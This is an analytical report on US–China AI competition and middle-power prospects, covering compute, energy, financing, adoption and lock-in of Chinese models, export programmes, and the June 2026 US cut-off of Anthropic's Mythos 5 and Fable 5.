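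Cheap power therefore gives China only a modest advantage now. If Chinese chip production tripled each year, as it might under Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, electricity would matter much more by the end of the decade. The chips Huawei makes in 2026 need less than 3 gigawatts at the efficiency in the example. After four years of tripling, one year's chips would need more than 200 gigawatts, or about half that if they were twice as efficient. Even China would have trouble supplying that much, so a breakthrough in chip production could eventually leave it short of power too.

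### Who pays for the build-out

The world invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025, and the IEA expects about $4 trillion more by 2030, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). That averages about $800 billion a year. Bank of America expects much faster growth, from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). Even if spending stayed at $1 trillion in 2027, those three years would total $4.1 trillion, more than the IEA expects in five. The two may define spending differently, but a gap this large shows that the size of the build-out is very uncertain.

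American companies do most of this spending, and they can no longer cover it from their own income and savings. The IEA concludes that the pace of construction will depend on financial markets, and especially on whether investors still expect AI to be profitable. A count of chips or power plants does not show this weakness. Investors can change their minds in a week, well within the years it takes to build a power plant.

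Borrowing adds to the danger. The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that AI companies' growing links with credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses for lenders. The IEA's figures imply that the largest technology companies would invest about $700 billion in 2026, up from just over $400 billion in 2025. Some of the financing is also circular. For example, a chipmaker may invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's own chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

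China relies more on the state, and its companies spend much less. In 2024 the government set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, which the leading American companies spend in less than a month. State funding depends less on share prices, so Beijing can keep paying for a chip factory that private investors would abandon. It can also keep paying for bad projects, as the empty data centres show. Local governments have less freedom, because many are deeply in debt. In November 2024 Beijing approved a 10 trillion yuan programme to refinance their off-the-books debts.

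### What a crash would change

After a financial crash, American companies would still have the chips they already own, but they would buy new ones more slowly. China might keep expanding, because its main limit is chip supply rather than money. The next table starts from the two countries' present shares of world compute, 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, and shows how many times China's compute the United States would have after two years.

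| American compute | If China's grows 50% a year | If China's doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year (no crash) | 12.8 times | 7.2 times |
| Grows 25% a year (mild crash) | 5.0 times | 2.8 times |
| Does not grow (severe crash) | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

The United States would still be ahead after a complete halt of two years, but in a third year China's compute would overtake America's if it kept doubling. Such a long halt is unlikely, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other profitable businesses and could cheaply buy the chips and half-finished data centres of bankrupt rivals. Companies that depend on outside investors to pay for their models, including some that develop the best American ones, would suffer much more.

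A crash would probably also shorten the queues for power, because speculative projects would drop out. The United States could then have more electricity than its companies could afford to use, at least for a while. Nvidia would need new buyers and have a stronger argument for selling to China. Washington might therefore come under pressure to loosen its export controls just as the American lead was shrinking.

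A slump would hurt China too. Its AI companies also raise private money, and a global recession would reduce the exports that support much of its economy. But Beijing treats chipmaking as a matter of national security and would probably protect Huawei and its suppliers before most other industries. The main danger for the United States is therefore a slump that lasts long enough for Chinese chip production to grow several times over.

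## Adoption and lock-in: dominance without the best model

China could also overtake the United States in AI without matching its compute or its best models, if more of the world came to depend on Chinese systems. First, Chinese companies would offer models that are much cheaper and good enough for most work. Chinese businesses and public agencies would use them on a huge scale, which would give developers income and experience. Chinese suppliers would then build data centres abroad, train local staff and help set technical standards. Finally, changing supplier would become so expensive that customers would stay even if American models were better. Without this lock-in, China could lose its customers as quickly as it won them.

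JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting advantage, and China as betting on wide adoption, exports and the use of AI in physical industry. Lower prices help China's bet. According to BCG, Kimi K2.6, the top Chinese model in May 2026, cost $1.71 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process and companies charge for. GPT-5.5, the top American model, cost $11.25.

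### Use inside China and the United States

The Chinese government introduced its "AI+" initiative in 2024 to spread AI through manufacturing, services, public administration and daily life. It wants AI agents and "intelligent terminals", such as phones with AI built in, to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These are only targets, and a phone might count towards them even if its owner never uses the AI.

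Actual use is also large. BCG reports a projection that China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. The Asia Society reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users. Public opinion helps too, since over 85 percent of people in China think AI products do more good than harm, compared with under 45 percent in the United States. But tokens measure volume, so a token of idle chat counts as much as one of engineering work.

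China also installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. BCG says China still has half as many robots relative to its size as the United States, but expects it to move ahead by 2030. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, so these figures measure automation more than AI.

The best current data for the United States come from Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses and can see what they buy. In mid-2026, 42.4 percent of its customers paid Anthropic and 39.5 percent paid OpenAI. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American companies, and their spending cannot be compared directly with Chinese token counts. China probably uses more AI by volume, but it is much less clear that Chinese companies get more out of it, partly because Ding found that they use cloud computing at half the American rate.

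### Downloads and paid use of Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are clearly ahead in downloads, but much less so in paid use.

| Measure | Date | Result for Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models | Total to March 2026 | 56% |
| Downloads of all models on Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | 41% |
| New models adapted from leading open ones | February 2026 | 70% |
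| Tokens that US companies buy through OpenRouter | July 2026 | About 60% |
| US businesses paying DeepSeek directly | April 2026 | 0.1% |

The first and third rows come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) and the second from Hugging Face (2026). Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones, but warn that a download is weak evidence of use. Automated tests can download the same small model repeatedly, and a company can download a large one once and serve it to millions of people. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are tiny compared with Kimi K3.

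OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models through one account, gives better evidence because its users choose models for actual work. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models received 4.5 percent of token traffic in the first half of 2025, and more than 30 percent of American companies' tokens in every week from early February 2026. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts their share at about 60 percent by July.

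Open Chinese models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. An OpenRouter analyst told reporters that they are 60 to 90 percent cheaper than the top American models. If all other tokens sold at top American prices, a 60 percent share of tokens would bring in only 13 to 38 percent of spending. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, which means its customers pay about seven times as much per token as everyone else.

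OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models and switch between them. Most companies do not use such platforms. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds that only 6.4 percent of businesses that pay for AI use them, or 3.6 percent of all Ramp's customers. Since the platforms sell closed models too, the share using Chinese models is probably lower. The table gives the South China Morning Post's figure for DeepSeek, from a time when 34.4 percent of businesses paid Anthropic. Businesses also seem to use Chinese models alongside American ones more than in place of them. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 96.4 percent of the businesses on these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

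Ramp's data miss some use of Chinese models. The American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on China's Kimi K2.5, so its customers rely on Chinese work but pay an American supplier. Some Chinese developers earn most of their money abroad, including MiniMax, which gets roughly 70 percent of its revenue from foreign customers. But in the American market, Chinese companies have won a large share of the cheap work and very little of the revenue.

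Low revenue gives Chinese companies a reason to stop giving their models away. Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep their best work proprietary, ByteDance already keeps Doubao closed, and the Asia Society reports a debate inside Alibaba about openness and revenue. However, the largest releases of 2026 are evidence against such a shift. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was open-weight. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba promised in August to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model.

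Beijing could also force companies to stop releasing open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted this since January 2025, yet the releases have continued. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability", and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance them.

### How an early lead can become permanent

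The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in 1989 how a product can win a market without being the best. In his model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Some naturally prefer one and some the other, but both technologies have increasing returns, which means each becomes more valuable to new buyers as more people use it. If one technology happens to get far enough ahead, even buyers who would have preferred its rival choose it, and its lead becomes permanent.

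Suppose countries choose one after another between an American and a Chinese AI package. Some care most about quality and value the American package at 10 points and the Chinese one at 7. Others care most about cost and have the opposite values. Each existing customer adds half a point to a package, because there are more trained engineers and more compatible software. If *A* countries already have the American package and *C* have the Chinese one, a country that cares about quality buys the Chinese package when:

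7 + 0.5*C* > 10 + 0.5*A*, or *C* − *A* > 6

The table shows the choice such a country makes when the American supplier has five customers.

| Chinese supplier's customers | Value of American package | Value of Chinese package | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 9.5 | American |
| 9 | 12.5 | 11.5 | American |
| 11 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Either |
| 12 | 12.5 | 13 | Chinese |

Once China is seven customers ahead, every later country buys the Chinese package, whatever its needs, and the lead keeps growing. If the United States were seven ahead instead, even countries that care about cost would buy the American package.

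The tipping point moves if the numbers change. If the American package became 3 points better, China would need a lead of 13 customers. If the benefit from other customers stopped growing after the first five, it could never add more than 2.5 points, so neither supplier could win over the other's natural customers. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later doubted that markets often get stuck with inferior products, because a company with a clearly better one can afford to pay customers to switch. AI lock-in therefore depends on how much customers gain from choosing what others use and how much it costs them to switch.

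### Models bind loosely, chips bind tightly

Customers can easily switch models. Werdmuller (2026) points out in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* that programmers can often connect their software to a different model and keep the same instructions. A company that spends $1 million a year on GPT-5.5 could buy the same number of tokens from Kimi K2.6 for about $152,000. If testing and adapting its software cost $100,000, the savings would cover that in about six weeks. The company could leave Kimi just as easily when a better model came out.

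In Lambert and Brand's data, the lead in open models passed from European to American to Chinese developers in about two years. European models' share of new adaptations fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent in February 2026. Meta's Llama models had 37 percent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, but a year later none of them was among the ten most used. The lead could easily change again. Leaders in closed models are not much more secure. After Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian wrote that "newcomers can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months", as The Decoder reports.

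The services around a model keep customers for longer. Werdmuller mentions connections to a company's other software, and contracts. Official approval can have the same effect. The Asia Society says the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for sensitive work, and cites reports that the military planned operations in Iran with a 20-month-old model.

Chips create even stronger lock-in, because developers write software for a particular kind of chip. BCG explains that most AI code written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would need rewriting to run on CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Owners also keep their chips for years, and their engineers learn the tools that go with them. At present this favours the United States, and even the leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips. Beijing is trying to reduce this dependence by requiring state-funded data centres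 to use Chinese chips. That is a sensible way out of lock-in, because users who switch together are not left alone on a system with few engineers and little software.

Cloud computing also favours American companies. The three largest American cloud providers have more than $1.4 trillion in contracted future revenue. *Tokenpolitik*, an article from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants more government support for American AI exports, notes that American companies trying Chinese models run them on American platforms. A popular Chinese model can therefore bring business to Amazon and Nvidia.

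Lock-in is strongest in the layers where the United States leads and weakest in open models, where China leads. That could change if Chinese developers designed their models to work best on Huawei chips. DeepSeek has already optimised its V4 model to run on them, and BCG expects moving between the two systems to become more expensive. If the best cheap models ran badly on Nvidia chips, customers who wanted them would have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware too.

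### Huawei's telecoms business as a precedent

Huawei has already become hard to replace in one industry. It sold phone networks around the world at low prices, often with loans from Chinese state banks, and became the largest maker of telecoms equipment. In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks, but gave them more than seven years, until the end of 2027, to do it.

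CSIS argues that these relationships now help Huawei sell AI. The company can offer a government a package of data centres, chips, software, training and maintenance, and it often already knows the country's networks and ministries. A weaker chip can still be attractive as part of an affordable package. CSIS lists Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Middle East as markets where Huawei is building such relationships. Trade also helps. BCG counts 78 countries in the Global South that trade more with China than with any other country.

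But Huawei's telecoms equipment was about as good as its competitors', and the company could make enough to meet demand. Its AI chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, and it cannot meet demand even in China. Phone networks also last longer than AI chips. Operators often build each generation on top of the previous one, which favours the supplier they already have, while a data centre's owner can reconsider its supplier every few years, when its chips become outdated. A country that likes Chinese models can also run them on Nvidia chips instead of buying Chinese hardware.

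### American exports and the two blocs

American companies have much more hardware to sell. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.) American companies would operate two-thirds of the chips in their own data centres there. If the chips matched the average performance of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

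The US government also wants to sell complete AI stacks, so that countries buy their chips, models and applications together from American companies. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports that groups of companies submitted 78 proposals. In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33. Stan explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) that American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", with faster export reviews and priority referrals for government financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to seek support for individual deals without offering a full stack.

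It is not clear how much the AI Exports Program adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could end up merely approving deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme would do more for American influence if it paid for data centres in poorer countries where Huawei is the only affordable bidder.

The export controls of November 2026 also work against the programme, because they cover Brazil and Indonesia, where CSIS says Huawei is building its business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Washington has a real smuggling problem, but each new condition makes American AI less attractive to a government that worries about losing access. In the worked example, if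 that worry took 3 points off the American package, a one-customer lead would be enough to tip the market to China.

The United States and China are now organising their partners into groups. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press story from October, describes Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China started with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The State Department says countries that take a serious part in a rival project cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says China has to court other countries, while the United States already has a strong network of allies.

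These blocs are still loose. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks, and its government has signed an investment deal of up to $10 billion involving Nvidia while also attracting record Chinese investment. Pax Silica's resources are also modest. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the United States and nine partners signed a declaration with a proposed $250 million fund, and it is unclear who will pay for it. CSIS reports that China plans to spend $295 billion on AI infrastructure. If Washington forces countries to choose, they could divide much more sharply into two camps, as Europe did during the early Cold War.

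### Whether market share brings political power

A supplier gains power over its customers mainly by being able to cut them off. In June, the United States cut customers off from two closed models, Mythos and Fable. China cannot do the same with an open-weight model, because customers keep working copies. It could refuse to release the next version, but customers could then switch to another company's model. The openness that helps Chinese models spread therefore gives Beijing very little leverage. Chips, repairs and cloud services are better tools for coercion, and so far the United States controls more of them.

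Influence can also be less direct. According to RAND research cited by CSIS, open models give China soft power by shaping technical education, standards and developers' habits. A model can also spread its maker's political views, although users can retrain it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1. These effects may be real, but they give a country much less influence than the ability to shut down another country's systems.

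CSIS compares AI infrastructure with the Suez Canal. Britain opposed the canal at first, then bought a large share of it in 1875, once British trade and the empire depended on it. The comparison works better for chips than for models. Ships had no other short route to Asia, and most AI developers have no good substitute for chips made in Taiwan, but they can choose among many models.

A strong market position may not change what a government does. Huawei's equipment was widely used in British networks, yet Britain decided to remove it despite objections from Beijing. A poorer country that owes money to China and has no other affordable supplier would find it much harder to do the same. So if China gained a large share of the AI market, it would probably have the most influence over countries that already depend on it, and much less over rich countries that can pay to switch.

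If China had most of the world's AI users but only a tenth of global compute, it would be a strong second pole that the United States would still have to plan around. To become the leading AI power through adoption, China would need foreign data centres to depend on Huawei's chips, but Huawei is unlikely to have many to spare for export by 2030.

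## What would create more than two AI powers

No country except the United States and China is close to being a pole in AI, but many governments want to depend less on those two. They often describe their goal as a "multipolar" AI world, and they use the word for three different outcomes:

- Several states train and run their own frontier models.
- Several states each control a bottleneck, something that AI developers elsewhere need and cannot easily replace.
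- Companies in many countries sell AI products, so customers have a wide choice.

Strictly, only the first would mean more than two poles. A wide choice of products can exist with any number of poles. For example, French hospitals might choose among fifty European diagnostic tools, all built on American models that Washington could withdraw. Controlling a bottleneck gives a state real power, but only over one part of the AI stack.

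### The candidates

| Candidate | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Large market, industrial companies, chipmaking machines | Little compute, divided governments |
| Gulf states | Money and energy | Few researchers, dependence on American chips |
| India | Many engineers, large market | Little compute and capital |
| Japan | Robotics, chipmaking materials and equipment | Little compute, late start in large models |
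| South Korea | Memory chips, good models | Small economy compared with the two leaders |
| United Kingdom | Researchers, expertise in testing models | Little compute, best-known laboratory owned by Google |
| A coalition of middle powers | Most of these strengths together | No common budget or government |

Outside the United States and China, South Korea has the best record in AI models. Its science ministry counts eight notable South Korean models for 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). These totals are higher than Stanford HAI's, probably because Epoch AI has since added models to its list, which already includes four more South Korean models from the first half of 2026. South Korean models are still weaker than the best American and Chinese ones, but South Korea also makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which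 the United States and China both need.

Japan is concentrating on robots. Its Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models that can understand and act in the physical world. The first large model is due around 2028, and one designed for robotics is due around 2030. The project plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, all of them subject to American export rules. That is less than half a percent of the chips Nvidia will make in 2026.

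The European Union has the largest economy of the candidates but little compute. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, puts Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure below 5 percent, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. It hopes to combine €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from investors. The five biggest American spenders invest that total, about $35 billion, in less than three weeks. The first sites should open around mid-2028. Europe's leading model developer, the French company Mistral, was seeking funding in June at a valuation of about $23 billion. Anthropic's valuation was roughly 40 times as high, as Semafor's *White House Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports.

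The Gulf states can pay for data centres and power them, but they do not necessarily control what they host. Under a deal with Qatar that the US Commerce Department announced in 2026, American companies would operate two-thirds of the exported chips. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from India and the United Arab Emirates that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

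A coalition of mid-sized economies has a better chance of becoming an AI power than any of its members alone. The Oxford Martin School thinks that these countries could train frontier models within a few years by pooling their compute, though they would have to invest much more to keep up afterwards. It also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from these countries or work in them. Many of those researchers may now work in the United States, so the figure includes people a coalition would still have to recruit.

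In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, slightly less than the average that the five biggest American spenders will each invest in 2026. Brookings' figures imply that the EU's economy is worth about $17 trillion, so even funding the whole project alone would cost the EU only about 0.7 percent of GDP a year. Middle powers could therefore afford to match the spending of one large American AI company. That might be enough for a frontier model, but the United States has several such companies.

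The harder problem is getting members to join. Leicht's ideal coalition contains the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. But Leicht concedes in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that Britain, South Korea and Japan may prefer their own deals with Washington, and suggests starting with Canada and as much of Europe as possible. That version would lack South Korea's memory chips and Japan's robots. Some companies are already working across borders. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, treats a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as part of a wider trend, but neither company is at the frontier.

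### How close a bottleneck comes to making a pole

A state that controls a bottleneck in the AI supply chain can deny AI to others, but it cannot build advanced AI with that alone. Although the Netherlands makes the only EUV lithography machines and could seriously disrupt the world's chipmaking, it could not train a rival to the best American models.

Such a threat also takes effect slowly. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year and its suppliers stop delivering chips for six months. After those six months, it has about 29 percent less compute than it would have had (1 − 1/√2), but it still has all the chips it started with. By contrast, a government that withdraws a closed model can end a customer's access in an evening.

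Cutting off supply also encourages customers to find another supplier. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and South Korean companies responded by buying elsewhere and developing substitutes. The owner of a bottleneck therefore often gains more from being able to cut off supply than from doing it. The owner may not be free to do it anyway, because American rules cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

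Taiwan comes closest to being a pole in this way, since both leaders have to plan around its chip factories. But they plan mainly for the danger of losing those factories, not for what Taiwan's government might do with AI. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands acted together, they could stop almost any country from expanding its compute, but they would still need their own models and data centres to become an AI power.

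### Whether AI sovereignty is achievable

AI sovereignty is a country's attempt to control its own AI stack. Segal doubts that it is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers, because frontier models may continue to need enormous amounts of compute, energy and money.

Chatham House, a London think tank, is more hopeful and argues that four trends could make the AI industry multipolar. Rising defence budgets give AI companies in smaller countries more customers. American AI companies are working more closely with their government, which makes foreigners warier of relying on them. Governments are becoming willing to pay extra for domestic suppliers. A fall in the value of AI companies could turn investors away from expensive frontier models and towards cheaper open ones. Chatham House thinks smaller countries have better chances in the races to spread AI through the economy and find new uses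 for it than in the race to invent the best models.

The main precedent offered for the defence argument is Silicon Valley, which Cold War military contracts helped to create. But Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who find it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Defence contracts could support a good maker of drone software in Ukraine or South Korea, but they are unlikely to pay for a frontier model.

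Brookings agrees with Segal that no middle power can match the leaders across the whole AI stack. It wants middle powers to share what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each country controls how it uses the results. It also wants them to concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. They could not compete with China on price, since it has about 2 million industrial robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan.

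The most promising part of this plan is government purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money on offer for the gigafactories. If they promised to buy AI systems from one another's companies, those companies could borrow against the orders. Airbus grew in a similar way. A single company was responsible for building the aircraft, and launch customers had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European project to create a shared cloud system, had no such company or orders, and spent years on standards without producing a competitor to the American providers. Brookings admits its plan would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

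These three accounts are more compatible than they look. Chatham House describes a market with more suppliers and Brookings wants countries to have more choice, and both could happen in Segal's bipolar world. They differ mainly over how much more useful the best models will be than slightly older ones. A country can manage without the newest model if an older one can run its power grid safely, but it will have to ask for access if defending the grid against hackers takes the newest.

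### The June 2026 cut-off

In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. The next day a well-known user of the social network X claimed to have found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that several accounts describe the order as the first export control on particular AI models rather than on hardware.

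The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. The company said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but its more general objection is strong. No developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all releases.

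Washington reversed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on rules for releasing future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI also temporarily limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

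The interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected only two new models, so it probably did little direct damage, but it clearly demonstrated American power. The United States treated close allies no better than anyone else. *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (The Next Web) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The British government denied that the prime minister had sought one, according to *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026).

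The episode also exposed a weakness in many plans for AI sovereignty, which often seek control by having data centres built on national territory. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that hosting data and compute in France would not stop Washington from cutting off American services there. Holding a model's parameters protects a country much better, even if that model is somewhat worse.

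### How governments responded

The Group of Seven (G7) leading democracies met in France three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models from companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Canada had announced a plan earlier in June to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

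Governments put much of their effort into regaining access to American models. The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries use the most advanced ones, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen supported shared access, arguing that Europe and the United States already use each other's technology, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). At the same summit, Canada backed a call from Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a US-led coalition, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Later that month, the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica group, which France had initially opposed.

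This is understandable, because a European frontier model would take years to build and banks needed to defend their systems immediately. But access remained uncertain after the controls ended. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. It reportedly declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test the model before release, though it had given access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the British exclusion "just the start of what is to come" in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

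### Bottlenecks and hedging

The Carnegie Endowment's advice to middle powers starts from this uncertainty. Winter-Levy and two colleagues recommend finding a bottleneck in the AI supply chain, because it would be useful in almost every future and most useful in the dangerous ones. In Chokepoint World, where American models pull far ahead, a country that supplies something essential is more likely to keep its access to them. Where the right choice is unclear, the three advise governments to gather information, keep options open and protect themselves against the worst outcomes, but not to wait for certainty before acting. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how valuable they would become.

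To hedge, a hospital system can write its software to work with several companies' models and keep an open-weight one ready in case it loses access to the others. A government can stockpile advanced chips, buy from more than one cloud provider and sign contracts that make it easy to move its data. For countries that align with one leader instead, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises putting the terms in writing and watching the risks, since these countries are betting that the leader will stay willing and able to supply them.

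Leicht now proposes that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. The economist Caffarra replies in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this would let American companies capture Europe's industry as well. She has a point, because the data and skills that are supposed to give Europe leverage could end up inside American systems. Her objection is weaker for physical bottlenecks such as Dutch lithography machines, because an American company that buys one doesn't learn how to make it.

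A country could follow all of this advice successfully and become harder to bully, but still not be an AI power, because it would depend on others for its most capable models.

### AI companies as possible poles

If poles did not have to be states, a few American companies would be stronger candidates than any middle power. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion in June, decides which foreign governments to offer its best model, and the EU negotiated with it for weeks. Newman argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) that private companies, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. Governments also depend on companies for information because companies understand their models better than regulators do.

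Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how far this power goes. The company refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before, and by threatening to end contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic sued, and the two sides were still in court in July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A national security directive on 5 June ordered government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products.

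Anthropic could refuse a customer, even a very powerful one, and survive the penalty, but it could not refuse the export order a week later. It withdrew its best public product within hours of receiving a single letter, because its offices, staff and most important customers are subject to American law. It could not easily move abroad either, since it would need huge numbers of chips that the US government can stop at the border.

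The leading companies are therefore part of the American pole. Their government does not fully control them, but they still have to obey it, even if other states have to plan around them. That could change if a company built superintelligence before its government understood what the company had. Segal warns that such a company might be able to launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons to seize power.

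### What would produce a third pole and what would prevent it

Cheap copying would help most countries get good models, but it would not be enough to create a third AI power. The United States would still have most of the world's AI compute and could run far more copies of any model. Other countries would also need many more chips, or a way to do the same work with fewer.

Slower returns to scale would help more. If a tenfold increase in compute brought only a small improvement, the leaders would gain little from their extra chips, and a coalition could catch up. But rising frontier costs could end the coalition's project just as it was producing results. Suppose a frontier programme costs $100 billion in its first year. If the cost rises by 10 percent a year, four years cost about $464 billion, which fits within Leicht's $500 billion. If it rises by 50 percent a year, the first three years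 use up $475 billion and the fourth alone costs almost $340 billion.

Pooling would matter because the necessary resources already exist but belong to many owners. Countries outside the United States and China host more AI compute combined than China does, but American companies own some of it, and no government can direct all of it. A coalition would need a common budget, a single organisation responsible for the model and a rule on who may use it in a crisis. Without such a rule, a member could fear being cut off by its partners as much as by Washington.

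Governments might accept these costs out of distrust, but only if they distrusted both the United States and China. A country that distrusts only the United States can turn to cheap Chinese models, and one that distrusts only China has even less reason to pay for a third option. Further access cut-offs would give middle powers a stronger reason to build their own models, but would also take away the best tools for doing so, including the models their programmers use and the model answers they might use as training data.

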